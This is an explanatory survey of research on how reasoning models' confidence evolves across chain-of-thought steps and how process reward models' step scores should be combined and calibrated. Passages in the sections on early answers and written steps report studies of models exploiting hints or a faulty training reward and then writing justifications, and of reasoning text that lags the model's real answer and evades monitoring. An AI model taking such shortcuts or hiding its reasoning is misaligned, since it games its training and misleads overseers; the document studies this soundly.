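Researchers often plot confidence only for solutions that turned out to be right. Confidence should rise in these plots, because selecting the correct cases afterwards uses information that the model didn't have. In the postmark example, if the model's probabilities are accurate, its confidence rises from 60% to about 76% on average among cases where the notice really was late, because most of those notices have a May postmark. Among cases where the notice was on time, it falls to about 37%. Weighted by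 60% and 40%, the two figures average to the original 60%.

*PACR* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. If a model is given the true answer before it writes its next step, that step will not, on average, lower the log probability the model assigns to the answer. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities obey Bayes' theorem, so it cannot be evidence that they do.

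Their experiments used models including Qwen2.5-Math-7B and GPT-OSS-20B, and measured the probability the model gave to the correct answer after every step. Steps raised this probability more often in chains that ended correctly than in chains that ended wrongly. Among the correct chains, they raised it more often in those that GPT-5 judged logically coherent than in those it judged spurious. In one solution, the step that introduced a formula for the roots of a cubic equation made the correct answer about 125 times as probable, while routine algebra changed its probability much less. This measure requires knowing the correct answer, so it can help in training but not when a user asks a new question.

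A user could instead track the model's confidence in its eventual answer. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) does this for Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images. Confidence grew at about the same rate whether the answer was right or wrong, so the growth would not have helped a user tell which it was. The growth does not violate the rule, since these curves also depend on knowing how each chain ended.

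### Longer chains and lower confidence

Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, asked eight models to give their confidence as a percentage with each final answer. On two sets of science questions, accuracy and stated confidence were both lower on longer chains. Expected calibration error stayed roughly level for chains of up to 10,000 tokens, then rose modestly in the smaller models. DeepSeek-R1's stated confidence fell more sharply on long chains, and its calibration error stayed lower.

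Results varied far more between models than between short and long chains. The table gives results for graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and short factual questions (SimpleQA). For SimpleQA, calibration error is calculated only on the questions a model attempted.

| Model | Science accuracy | Calibration error | Factual accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, no special reasoning training | 39% | 0.41 | 5% | 0.62 |
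| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, trained on another model's long chains | 63% | 0.22 | 7% | 0.70 |
| Skywork-32B, then rewarded for correct answers | 64% | 0.17 | 7% | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-V3, no special reasoning training | 49% | 0.35 | 21% | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1, rewarded for correct answers | 69% | 0.08 | 30% | 0.32 |

Models trained to reason were better calibrated on questions that need reasoning. On questions that mostly need memory, the smaller ones were no better calibrated than models without that training, and they rarely declined to answer. Over two factual benchmarks, Qwen2.5-32B declined 2,492 times, while the reasoning-trained R1-Distill-Qwen-32B declined only 76 times.

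A model may be less confident on longer chains because the problems are harder, rather than because it is adding up the risk of each step. Zhou and colleagues separated length from difficulty by following the same chains over time on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. They forced a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, to give an answer every 512 tokens. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among unfinished chains fell by 8.3 percentage points. Accuracy on the chains that kept going rose by 8.5 points, but chains on easy problems finished and left the group, which lowered the overall figure by 16.8 points. The other five models they tested showed the same pattern wherever accuracy fell.

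They also took 379 points at which the small model already had the right answer, and had it continue four times from each. At 348 of them, it kept the right answer every time. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 percentage points, mostly because of a few problems. So on most of these problems, a model would be wrong to lower its confidence merely because it had been thinking for a long time.

### Judging each step or the whole answer

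*Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* (Mavi, Jaroria and Sun, 2025) compares confidence in a whole response with the lowest confidence given to any one step. A fine-tuned Llama model with 11 billion parameters solved school mathematics problems with a calculator, in about five steps each, and answered questions in conversations of about 13 turns. The table reports *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen faulty response receives lower confidence than a randomly chosen sound one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

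| Source of confidence | Mathematics, whole | Mathematics, by step | Conversation, whole | Conversation, by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage the model states | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Internal activity | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

Judging each step separately worked much better in the conversations. In mathematics, it made token probabilities worse than guessing, probably because the calculator's output altered those probabilities. The model's stated percentages were of little use in either task.

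The lowest step confidence is a reasonable score for ranking responses, but it is only an upper limit on the probability that every step is right. In the conversations, the model got 81% of individual answers right, but it got every answer right in only 16% of conversations. The lowest confidence would therefore far overestimate that probability, even if every step were perfectly calibrated. The product rule gives an estimate that is too low, about 6% for a conversation of average length, which suggests that mistakes cluster in certain conversations.

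The two ways of judging also estimate different probabilities, one that every step is correct and the other that the answer is correct. In 60 of 879 mathematics problems, the model reached the right answer through a faulty step. Low confidence in those cases is right for the full set of steps but wrong for the answer. The model's stated step confidences flagged none of the 60.

A model's internal activity may contain more information about individual steps than the model reports. Chen, Hu and Hong (2025), in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained probes on Llama models, and the best probes distinguished right steps from wrong ones with up to 85% accuracy. However, GPT-4o had written the wrong steps by altering correct ones, so the probes may have learned to detect another model's planted errors, which may not resemble a model's own mistakes.

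### Doubt that gets lost in writing

A model's confidence is most likely to go wrong through the best-guess mistake, which people make too. The model writes down an uncertain step and then treats it as fact. Suppose a smudged postmark is 70% likely to say 3 May, which would make the notice late, and 30% likely to say 3 April, which would make it on time. The model should then be 70% confident that the notice was late. If it writes "The notice went out on 3 May" and treats that as fact, its confidence rises to 100% without any new evidence.

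A model that always writes the more likely date will break the no-drift rule, since its confidence predictably rises from 70% to 100%. But language models often choose their words at random, in proportion to probability. Such a model would write 3 May in 70% of its chains and become certain that the notice was late. In the other 30%, it would write 3 April and become certain that the notice was on time. Its average confidence would stay at 70%, so a martingale score near zero cannot rule out that each chain is badly overconfident. The model's expected Brier score would be 0.42, twice the 0.21 it would get by keeping its confidence at 70%.

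A model does not have to lose its uncertainty in this way. As it writes, it can use the internal activity from earlier positions as well as the words themselves, and that activity may retain some trace of the uncertainty. It can also recheck a step.

Zhou and colleagues tested how a model treats a false statement in its own reasoning. At 90 points where the small model had the right answer, they inserted a sentence that claimed an error and gave a wrong answer as the correction. When forced to answer immediately, the model gave the planted answer 64% of the time and the right one 32%. When allowed to continue, it ended with the right answer 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the planted sentence. So the model often accepted the false claim at first but usually corrected it. Recovery may be easier here than in ordinary use, because the model had already solved the problem and could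 redo the mathematics. If it had misread a postmark, it would have to look at the document again to correct the error.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with all its earlier answers in view. Its average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The early shift violates the no-drift rule because the model had received no new information. Starting with five answers that the model had given independently removed most of the shift. These were repeated answers rather than steps of an argument, so the result shows only that a model's own output can change its beliefs.

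Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, propose a stronger mechanism called *hypothesis lock-in*. A model settles on a hypothesis in its first few words, and everything it writes afterwards fits that hypothesis. As the consistent text gets longer, the model becomes more confident but no more likely to be right. This follows from their assumptions, which do not allow the model to change its hypothesis.

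Their evidence is weak. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 47 trick questions with four limits on reasoning, and some wrong answers persisted when the limit rose. But they report an average confidence more than 25 points above accuracy at every limit, and expected calibration errors of 0.104, 0.050 and 0.015 as the limit rose. Those figures are incompatible, because expected calibration error can't be smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy.

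Lock-in therefore remains a conjecture. None of these experiments tested it directly, which would mean writing the same step once as fact and once with the uncertainty stated ("probably 3 May"), then comparing the model's confidence in the conclusion.

### Settling on an answer early

A model may also settle on its answer before it has written much. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning chains from two 32-billion-parameter models at eleven points, made the model answer at each point, and measured how often these answers matched its eventual answer. They called a chain prematurely confident if agreement did not clearly rise as the chain went on. They used o3-mini to count logical flaws in the chains.

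| Benchmark | Flaws per chain, premature | Flaws per chain, gradual |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense (CSQA) | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| Law school admission test (LSAT) | 5.84 | 4.36 |
| Multi-step stories (MuSR) | 1.14 | 1.05 |

The difference is large only for common-sense questions. For those questions, it persisted when the team looked only at correct answers and used a slightly stricter cut-off, with flaws in 12.5% of premature chains and 3.7% of gradual ones.

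One published example casts doubt on the flaw counts. The question asks which idea a man called James would *not* like. The model wrote that James would probably favour one option, "control model", and then answered "manual". The model was right to reject an option it thought James would favour, but Gai and colleagues present its answer as contradicting its reasoning.

A model that knows the answer from the start should be confident from the start and stay confident. Its chain then carries less weight as evidence, because the model would have given the same answer without it.

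The more worrying case is a model that takes its answer from an improper source and then writes a justification. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, created such cases with small Qwen models. Some prompts claimed that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. In a second set-up, the question's index number revealed the answer, and in a third, a faulty training reward accepted any number divisible by 5. A chain counted as a shortcut if its answer passed only with the hint or the faulty reward in place. The table shows how well early confidence identified shortcuts in mathematics, measured by AUROC.

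| Reading of confidence | Professor's hint | Hidden number | Faulty reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Agreement among forced answers | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Asking whether the answer would pass | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Stated number | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| How concentrated the answer probabilities are | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The last method is the team's own. Measuring the probability of the correct answer fails under the faulty reward because the shortcut leads to a different answer. The model's stated confidence is useless or misleading in most of these tests, even though its answers and token probabilities show that it has already settled on an answer.

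High confidence can be a bad sign on hard problems. Kong, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling*, measured how strongly GPT-OSS-120B favoured its most likely next tokens while writing programs. Correct programs had higher average confidence across all problems, but on problems that the model solved less than 20% of the time, wrong programs averaged 9.03 on the team's scale, against 8.79 for correct ones. The team suggests that early certainty on a hard problem means the model has missed the alternatives.

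### Training for calibrated confidence

Developers commonly train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A confident mistake then costs no more than a hesitant one. One remedy is to have the model state a confidence and to penalise the squared gap between it and the outcome, as the Brier score does. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states c, the average penalty is

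p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²,

which is smallest when c = p. The model does best by reporting its true chance of being right.

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, compared several kinds of training. *Rewarding Doubt* and *RLCR* reward stated confidence that matches correctness. The team's own method, *CSR*, measures confidence by how much the model's answers agree, instead of having the model state it. In training, the model answers each question eight times, and CSR rewards correct answers for agreeing with the others and wrong answers for disagreeing. The table gives average calibration error on four sets of factual questions.

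| Training | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| RLCR | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| CSR | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

The figures for Rewarding Doubt and RLCR use stated confidence and the others use agreement, so the comparison is uneven. Even so, training for calibration usually helped. Training that rewarded only correct answers made little difference here, but Zeng and colleagues found better calibration in models trained this way. Their study compared finished models that also differed in other ways, and it used harder reasoning questions.

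All of these figures describe final answers, so they don't show whether a model's confidence in an intermediate step reflects how likely that step is to be correct. A model could learn to state a well-calibrated percentage at the end just by learning how often it is right on each kind of question, while still treating every uncertain step as fact.

Two other methods reward confidence partway through the reasoning, but neither rewards calibration. Yoon and colleagues reward steps that make the correct answer more probable. Gai and colleagues reward confidence that starts low and builds up. On a puzzle that requires combining numbers to reach a target, their method raised accuracy by 42 percentage points, more than tripling it, and cut flawed reasoning by 48 points. But the method also penalises a model for being confident early when it has good reason to be. A model that learned to always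 start out doubtful would become predictably more confident as it reasoned, which the no-drift rule forbids.

### Whether the answer depends on the written steps

All calculations over a chain assume that the answer came from the steps. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested this on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At many points in each chain, they predicted the final answer by probing the model's internal activity, by forcing it to answer at that point, and by having another model read the text so far and report whether the reasoning had reached an answer.

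On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before a reader of the text could tell what the answer would be. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe, the forced answers and the reader all began near chance and improved together. The team measured the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the reader's accuracy grew. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions some of the model's text lagged behind the answer it had already reached.

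Removing steps gave a similar result. Stopping a chain as soon as the probe was confident cut up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux with similar accuracy, but only 30% on GPQA-Diamond. The removed text may still have served as a check that found no errors. Steps where the model backtracked or revised its reasoning appeared mainly in chains where the probe's prediction also shifted a lot, so at least some of the written hesitation reflected real uncertainty.

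Larger models in the DeepSeek-R1 family settled on their answers earlier, and the newest models may need even less text. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) finds that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text.

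If the model settled the answer without the written steps, an error in them is only weak evidence that the answer is wrong. The notice example assumed that the answer was right 60% of the time when some step was wrong. Suppose instead that the model gets 95% of such questions right without writing anything, and that the mistakes in its written steps are unrelated to the mistakes it makes when it answers without writing. The answer is then 95% likely to be right even if the reader finds an error in step 3. In the terms used for chains of claims, α and β are equal, and the steps have no influence on the answer.

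Unwritten reasoning can also hide errors. If the model worked through ten inferences and wrote down four, someone who checks the four separately may miss a mistake in the other six. The chain rule still holds for the written claims, but each factor has to include the risk of error in any steps omitted since the previous claim, which a reader can't estimate directly. A reader can still check the written chain as an argument, however the model found its answer. If the chain is complete and every step is correct, the conclusion follows.

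## What verifiers' step scores measure and how to combine them

A process reward model usually gives each step a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.80 may estimate the probability that the step is correct, or the prefix success probability, which is the chance that the solution will end in the right answer.

The two probabilities can differ widely. In the notice example, misreading the date was a wrong step, but the answer was still right. Conversely, the first line of a solution may be correct even though the model solves such problems only one time in twenty. The labels in the training data determine which probability a verifier estimates, and therefore how to combine its scores.

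### Labels for whether a step is correct

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained a verifier on human judgements of individual steps in mathematical solutions. They released 800,000 of these judgements, and their system solved 78% of a representative set of problems from the MATH benchmark. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that a step can be labelled correct, neutral or incorrect, and that the label need not show whether the model is on the right path.

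A language model can replace the human annotators. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct read each solution paragraph by paragraph and stop at the first error.

Annotators also need a rule for steps that come after an error. Suppose the period in the notice example began on 1 May, but the model wrote 1 April. Its conclusion that the notice was late follows from the wrong date, but is false. Lightman and colleagues did not label any steps after the first incorrect one. The annotators for *AutoPRM* (2024) looked for the first significant error, and every step from there on counted as incorrect. A third option is to judge each later step on its own merits. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) remarks that earlier work had no formal definition of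 a correct step, and that a later step need not depend on every step before it.

This choice changes what the score estimates.

| Treatment of steps after the first error | What the score for step k estimates | How to get the all-steps probability |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | Probability that step k is right if all earlier steps are | Multiply the scores |
| All incorrect | Probability that steps 1 to k are all right | Take the last score |
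| Each judged on its merits | Probability that step k is sound in itself | Multiply, but only if errors are independent |

If a solution has three steps, each 95% likely to be right when the earlier ones are, the probability that all three are right is about 0.86. A perfect verifier that scores each step on the assumption that the earlier ones are right gives 0.95 each time, and the product of its scores is 0.86. A perfect verifier that scores the probability that every step so far is right gives 0.95, 0.90 and 0.86, so its last score is already the probability for the whole solution. Multiplying those three scores would give 0.74, which is too low.

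### Labels from sampled continuations

Human labels are expensive, so many developers estimate the prefix success probability instead. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues collected about 500,000 questions with known answers and had models write six to eight solutions to each. A model wrote eight independent continuations from every step. A *soft label* is the share of the eight that reached the known answer. A *hard label* is 1 if any continuation reached it and 0 otherwise. The team discarded all steps after the first step labeled 0.

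Eight continuations give a rough estimate of a prefix's success probability. If the true probability is 80%, all eight will succeed about 17% of the time, and five or fewer will succeed about 20% of the time. Hard labels can also be wrong about whether a step is sound. If a model can finish a difficult problem 10% of the time from a sound first step, all eight continuations will fail 43% of the time, and the step will get a 0. A faulty step gets a 1 if even one continuation recovers from the fault or reaches the answer by luck.

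When Zhang, Zheng and colleagues required more successes before labeling a step correct, their verifiers became worse at both choosing solutions and finding errors. A stricter threshold may guard against lucky recoveries, but it also mislabels more sound steps on hard problems.

### When multiplication counts the same doubt twice

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, build the chain rule into the verifier. For each step, the verifier estimates a hazard h, which is the chance that this step is the first to go wrong, given that no earlier step has. The probability of reaching step T without going wrong is then

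(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_T).

*Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) also multiplies step probabilities, and notes that if the error rate is the same at every step, the position of the first error follows a geometric distribution. With a 5% error rate per step, the first error falls on step 1 in 5% of chains and on step 2 in 4.75%.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues define a solution as going wrong when it can no longer reach the right answer. By this definition, a model that misreads the date but still concludes correctly has not gone wrong. Their product estimates the probability that the answer is right, and it equals the probability that every step is right only because their definition excludes harmless errors. In the terms used for chains of claims, this definition sets β to zero.

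Prefix success scores do not need to be multiplied. Suppose a verifier gives scores of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 to the three steps of a finished solution. The last score already covers the whole solution, so the probability that the answer is correct is 0.80. Multiplying the three gives 0.61, which is too low because all three scores can reflect the same doubts about the final answer. The error grows with the number of steps. If the score stays at 0.90 for twenty steps, the product is 0.12.

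Prefix success can also rise, as when a model finds the key idea halfway through. Scores of 0.50, 0.90 and 0.99 multiply to 0.45, although the answer is almost certainly right. What can be multiplied are the changes from one step to the next. In the first example,

0.90 × (0.85 / 0.90) × (0.80 / 0.85) = 0.80,

because everything except the last score cancels.

### Four rules and what each assumes

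Developers combine step scores in several ways. Using the *product* assumes that each score is conditional on the earlier steps being right. Using the *last score* assumes that each score already accounts for doubt about earlier steps. Using the *minimum* treats a solution as no better than its weakest step. If the scores measure step correctness, the minimum is an upper limit on the probability that all steps are correct. The *average* corresponds to neither that probability nor the probability that the answer is correct, since high scores on many good steps can offset a low score on a fatal one.

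The rules can disagree about which solution is best, as in these three invented cases.

| Rule | A: four steps at 0.95 | B: ten steps at 0.97 | C: ten steps, the fifth at 0.30 and the rest at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| Last score | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Average | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

The product is highest for A, the minimum and average are highest for B, and the last score is highest for C. If these are step-correctness scores, C is a bad choice because it probably contains an error. But C is the best choice if they are prefix success scores, because the model has recovered from whatever went wrong at step 5.

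Some developers use the *geometric mean*, which is the product of n scores raised to the power 1/n. It removes the penalty for length, which helps when comparing solutions where one is split into finer steps than the other. But it also ignores the real added risk of error in a longer chain, so it cannot be used as the probability that every step is correct.

### What happens when researchers compare the rules

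The usual test is *best-of-N*, in which a model writes N solutions to a question, the verifier picks one, and researchers count how often the chosen answer is right. Lightman and colleagues defined a solution's score as the probability that every step is correct, which they calculated by multiplying the step scores. Using the minimum step score instead made little difference. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reported that using the last step's score worked poorly for verifiers trained on human labels and much better for those trained on continuations, as the theory predicts.

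Zhang, Zheng and colleagues drew the same conclusion from a larger comparison, but their detailed results are less consistent. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers over seven sets of questions, mostly mathematical, with eight solutions to choose from for each question.

| Verifier | Source of its labels | Last | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | Continuations | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
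| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Continuations | 63.1 | 64.9 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | People | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Continuations and a judge model, where they agreed | 66.1 | 67.6 | 67.1 |

The first verifier fits the theory and the second does not, although both learned from continuations. When a larger model wrote the solutions, the last score lost its advantage with the first verifier too (69.3, against 69.5 for the product). Choosing the most common of the eight answers gave 66.2% in the main comparison, more than any rule achieved with the first three verifiers.

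Later comparisons also found modest differences. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) found that, with its own verifier, the last score and the product gave average results within about one percentage point of each other for each model reported. In *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025), the average did slightly better than the minimum, but the developers chose the minimum because a single error invalidates a proof. In *Grounding the Score* (2026), which compared five rules on questions about images, the geometric mean was best or nearly best.

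One reason for the small differences is that many verifiers often give their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer. Four of the open verifiers that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues examined did this in more than 40% of solutions. In those solutions, the minimum and the last score are the same, and the product depends heavily on that score. These verifiers were largely judging the answer, although they were meant to judge the process.

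Hard labels may also make the two targets harder to tell apart. If a label records only whether the right answer can still be reached, and training on each solution stops at the first step labeled 0, the score estimates the probability that this step keeps the answer reachable, given that the earlier steps did. This is the conditional probability required for multiplying scores across steps, even though the labels came from continuations.

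In tests by Zhang, Shan and colleagues, training the verifier to satisfy the chain rule helped somewhat. When choosing among 128 solutions by Qwen2.5-3B to MATH500 problems, their verifier chose correctly 56.6% of the time, against 54.6% for an ordinary process reward model. With eight solutions, the ordinary model was slightly ahead. Without labels for the position of the first error, the verifier's accuracy with 128 solutions fell to 38.2%, because a wrong final answer implies that the product should be low but doesn't show which factor to lower. With a tenth of the position labels, accuracy was 47.6%, and with half of them it was 55.0%.

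A newer verifier from *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses the last step's score. It averaged 74.4% over six solution-writing models, compared with 73.4% for the chain-rule verifier with added training on outcomes. The two verifiers were also trained differently, so the result does not show that using the last score is better.

### Good rankings from bad probabilities

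Best-of-N doesn't test whether a verifier's scores are good probabilities, because it uses only their order. Suppose three solutions to a hard question have a 30%, 20% and 10% chance of being right, and a verifier scores them 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97. Best-of-N picks the solution most likely to be right, but that solution has a 70% chance of being wrong, although its score implies 1%.

Multiplying prefix success scores may not change which candidate is chosen. If all the candidates have about the same number of steps and their scores follow similar paths, the products will rank them much as the last scores would, but will still be far too low as probabilities.

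The order of solutions within one question also doesn't show whether scores are comparable across questions. A user who wants to send the least certain tenth of all answers to a human checker needs a score of 0.80 to mean the same thing for every question. Zhang, Shan and colleagues tested this by ranking the solutions to different questions together. Their verifier concentrated right answers near the top of the ranking more than the other verifiers did.

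### How far leading verifiers overestimate success

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, compared verifiers' scores with prefix success. To measure prefix success, they had the model that wrote each solution continue it several times from each of many points, and counted how many continuations ended correctly. The table shows the expected calibration error of their main verifier, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, before and after their correction, on MATH500 and on harder problems from the AIME competition.

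| Model writing the solutions | MATH500, before | After | AIME, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.07 |

Most of the errors were overestimates. The smallest figure is less impressive than it looks, because Llama-3.2-1B solves only 0.4% of the AIME problems, so a verifier that always predicted a zero chance of success would do about as well.

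The large errors that Park and colleagues measured before correction result from reading a step-correctness score as a prefix success probability, and do not show that the verifier is bad at judging steps. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues built the verifier to judge whether a step is correct, which they distinguish from predicting future success. A correct first step on an AIME problem deserves a score near 1, even if the model will probably fail later. As Park and colleagues point out, the verifier also has no information about which model will continue the solution, so its score cannot accurately predict success for both a weak model and a strong one.

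Their correction replaces the verifier's final layer with one that gives several estimates of prefix success, including low, middle and high ones. They trained this layer on continuations for 500 questions from the MATH training set, separately for each solution-writing model. The low estimate is meant to exceed the true value only 10% of the time, so the training penalty for setting it too high is nine times the penalty for setting it too low by the same amount. Standard corrections that apply one adjustment to every score, such as temperature scaling, reduced the error less and mostly failed on AIME, because the size of the overestimate varies with the problem and the step.

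The corrected scores can help decide how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the number needed for a 99% chance of at least one success is

log(0.01) / log(1 − p), rounded up.

That is 7 attempts if p is 50% and 44 if p is 10%. An inflated estimate of 99% would call for only one.

On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B reached 85.4% with a fixed 64 attempts per question. When uncorrected scores set the number of attempts, it made about one per question and scored 79.9%, no better than a single attempt. With the corrected low estimates, it reached 83.7% using 23% of the attempts. The savings were small on AIME, where with the corrected scores the model still used more than 90% of the attempts. The formula also guarantees only that a correct solution is probably among the attempts, and the verifier still has to identify it.

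### A score with its own reliability

Two verifier scores of 0.80 may have very different support. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, train a verifier to give two numbers for each prefix, a mean μ and a concentration κ. Together they describe a *Beta distribution*, a curve over the possible values of the prefix success probability. The higher κ is, the more tightly the curve gathers around μ, with a standard deviation of

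√(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1)).

If μ is 0.80, the standard deviation is about 0.18 when κ is 4 and 0.04 when κ is 99. If a model then writes 16 new continuations and eight succeed, Bayes' theorem implies that the estimate should fall to 0.56 when κ is 4 but only to 0.76 when κ is 99.

Each training label is the number of successes among 16 continuations. The verifier learns to assign high probability to that count, rather than to match a percentage exactly. Training heavily penalizes a narrow curve in the wrong place, so the verifier should use a high κ only where its estimates are usually close.

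Averaged over the curve, the probability of success is μ whether reliability is high or low, so low reliability alone doesn't make the answer less likely to be right. The concentration shows how much further sampling could change the estimate, which matters when deciding where to use more computation.

Li and colleagues used it for this purpose on four sets of mathematical questions about images. Their system sampled solutions in batches and stopped when the leading solution's pessimistic score was higher than every rival's optimistic score. Otherwise it cut off a rival solution at a weak or uncertain step and sampled new endings. This used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than always writing 16 solutions, and accuracy was about one percentage point higher on average. When the system estimated uncertainty from an ordinary verifier's scores alone, it was less accurate in every test and usually used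 more tokens.

They also used reliability to choose among 16 finished solutions, penalizing uncertain steps. This raised average accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points over an ordinary verifier, depending on the base model, but barely changed how well wrong steps were detected. Both verifiers averaged prefix success scores over all the steps, although only the last score estimates the probability that the final answer is correct. The tests measured whether the choices improved, not whether the true success rates fall within the predicted curves as often as they should.

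### Calibrating step scores with a hundred labels

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, study step-correctness scores from a 26-billion-parameter language model with an added output layer. The model answers a multiple-choice question by giving each option a probability, without writing any text. To check a step, they show the model the solution up to that point and ask whether the step is correct. They ask with the options in both orders and average the results, since models tend to favour certain positions.

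A *Platt fit* then corrects the probabilities. It multiplies the logarithm of the odds by one number and adds another, both learned from labelled examples. In a similar fit for judging final answers, the numbers were 1.036 and −0.556, which turn a raw 80% into about 71%.

They tested the step scores on 16,548 human-labeled steps, repeatedly fitting the correction on half of the questions and measuring on the other half.

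| Source of step scores | Labels for the fit | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their model | 0 | 0.073 | 0.051 | 0.972 |
| Their model | 100 | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.972 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 100 | 0.012 | 0.051 | 0.954 |
| The same base model, without the special training | 100 | 0.015 | 0.058 | 0.940 |

A hundred labels cut the calibration error of Agnihotri and Kapoor's model from 0.073 to 0.011, but the rival verifiers' errors fell almost as low. Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore compare Brier scores, on which their model still does better. The third row supports the earlier reading of Park and colleagues' results, because the verifier that was off by up to 0.51 when predicting success is well calibrated for step correctness after a simple fit.

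A correction fitted on one kind of problem may not suit another. When Agnihotri and Kapoor used their final-answer scores to train a small model on problems it mostly failed, the scores averaged 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were right. On computer programs, answers with a raw score above 0.9 were right 74% of the time.

Multiplying step scores also compounds small errors in them. If each step is 96% likely to be right and the verifier gives it 97%, then over twenty steps the product of the scores is 54%, while the true probability that every step is right is 44%. A low average calibration error over all steps doesn't rule this out. It also doesn't show that the scores are calibrated among steps whose predecessors are all right, which the product requires.

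Agnihotri and Kapoor's second question is which step contains the first error, with "no step" as an option. The probability they put on "no step" directly estimates the probability that every step is correct, so there is no need to multiply step probabilities. The probability on each other option is the chance that the first error is at that step. If they put 80% on "no step", 5% on step 1 and 15% on step 2, the hazard at step 2 (the probability that it is wrong given that step 1 is correct) is 15/95, or about 16%.

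### Can verifiers find the first error?

*ProcessBench* is a benchmark of 3,400 mathematical solutions in which a verifier must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the verifier's accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on solutions without one, so a verifier that approves everything scores zero. The table averages scores over four sets of problems, from school arithmetic to olympiad level.

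| Verifier | F1 |
|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, trained on continuations | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, trained on human labels | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 |
| Agnihotri and Kapoor's model, step by step | 77.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 |
| o1-mini | 87.9 |

Agnihotri and Kapoor's figure uses 100 labels and random halves of the benchmark. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 72.2 under the same procedure. Their single question about the first error scored 76.4, nearly as high as asking about each step. A 2024 reasoning model, long since overtaken by newer models, scored highest. It could write out an analysis before answering, which takes far more computation than producing a single score.

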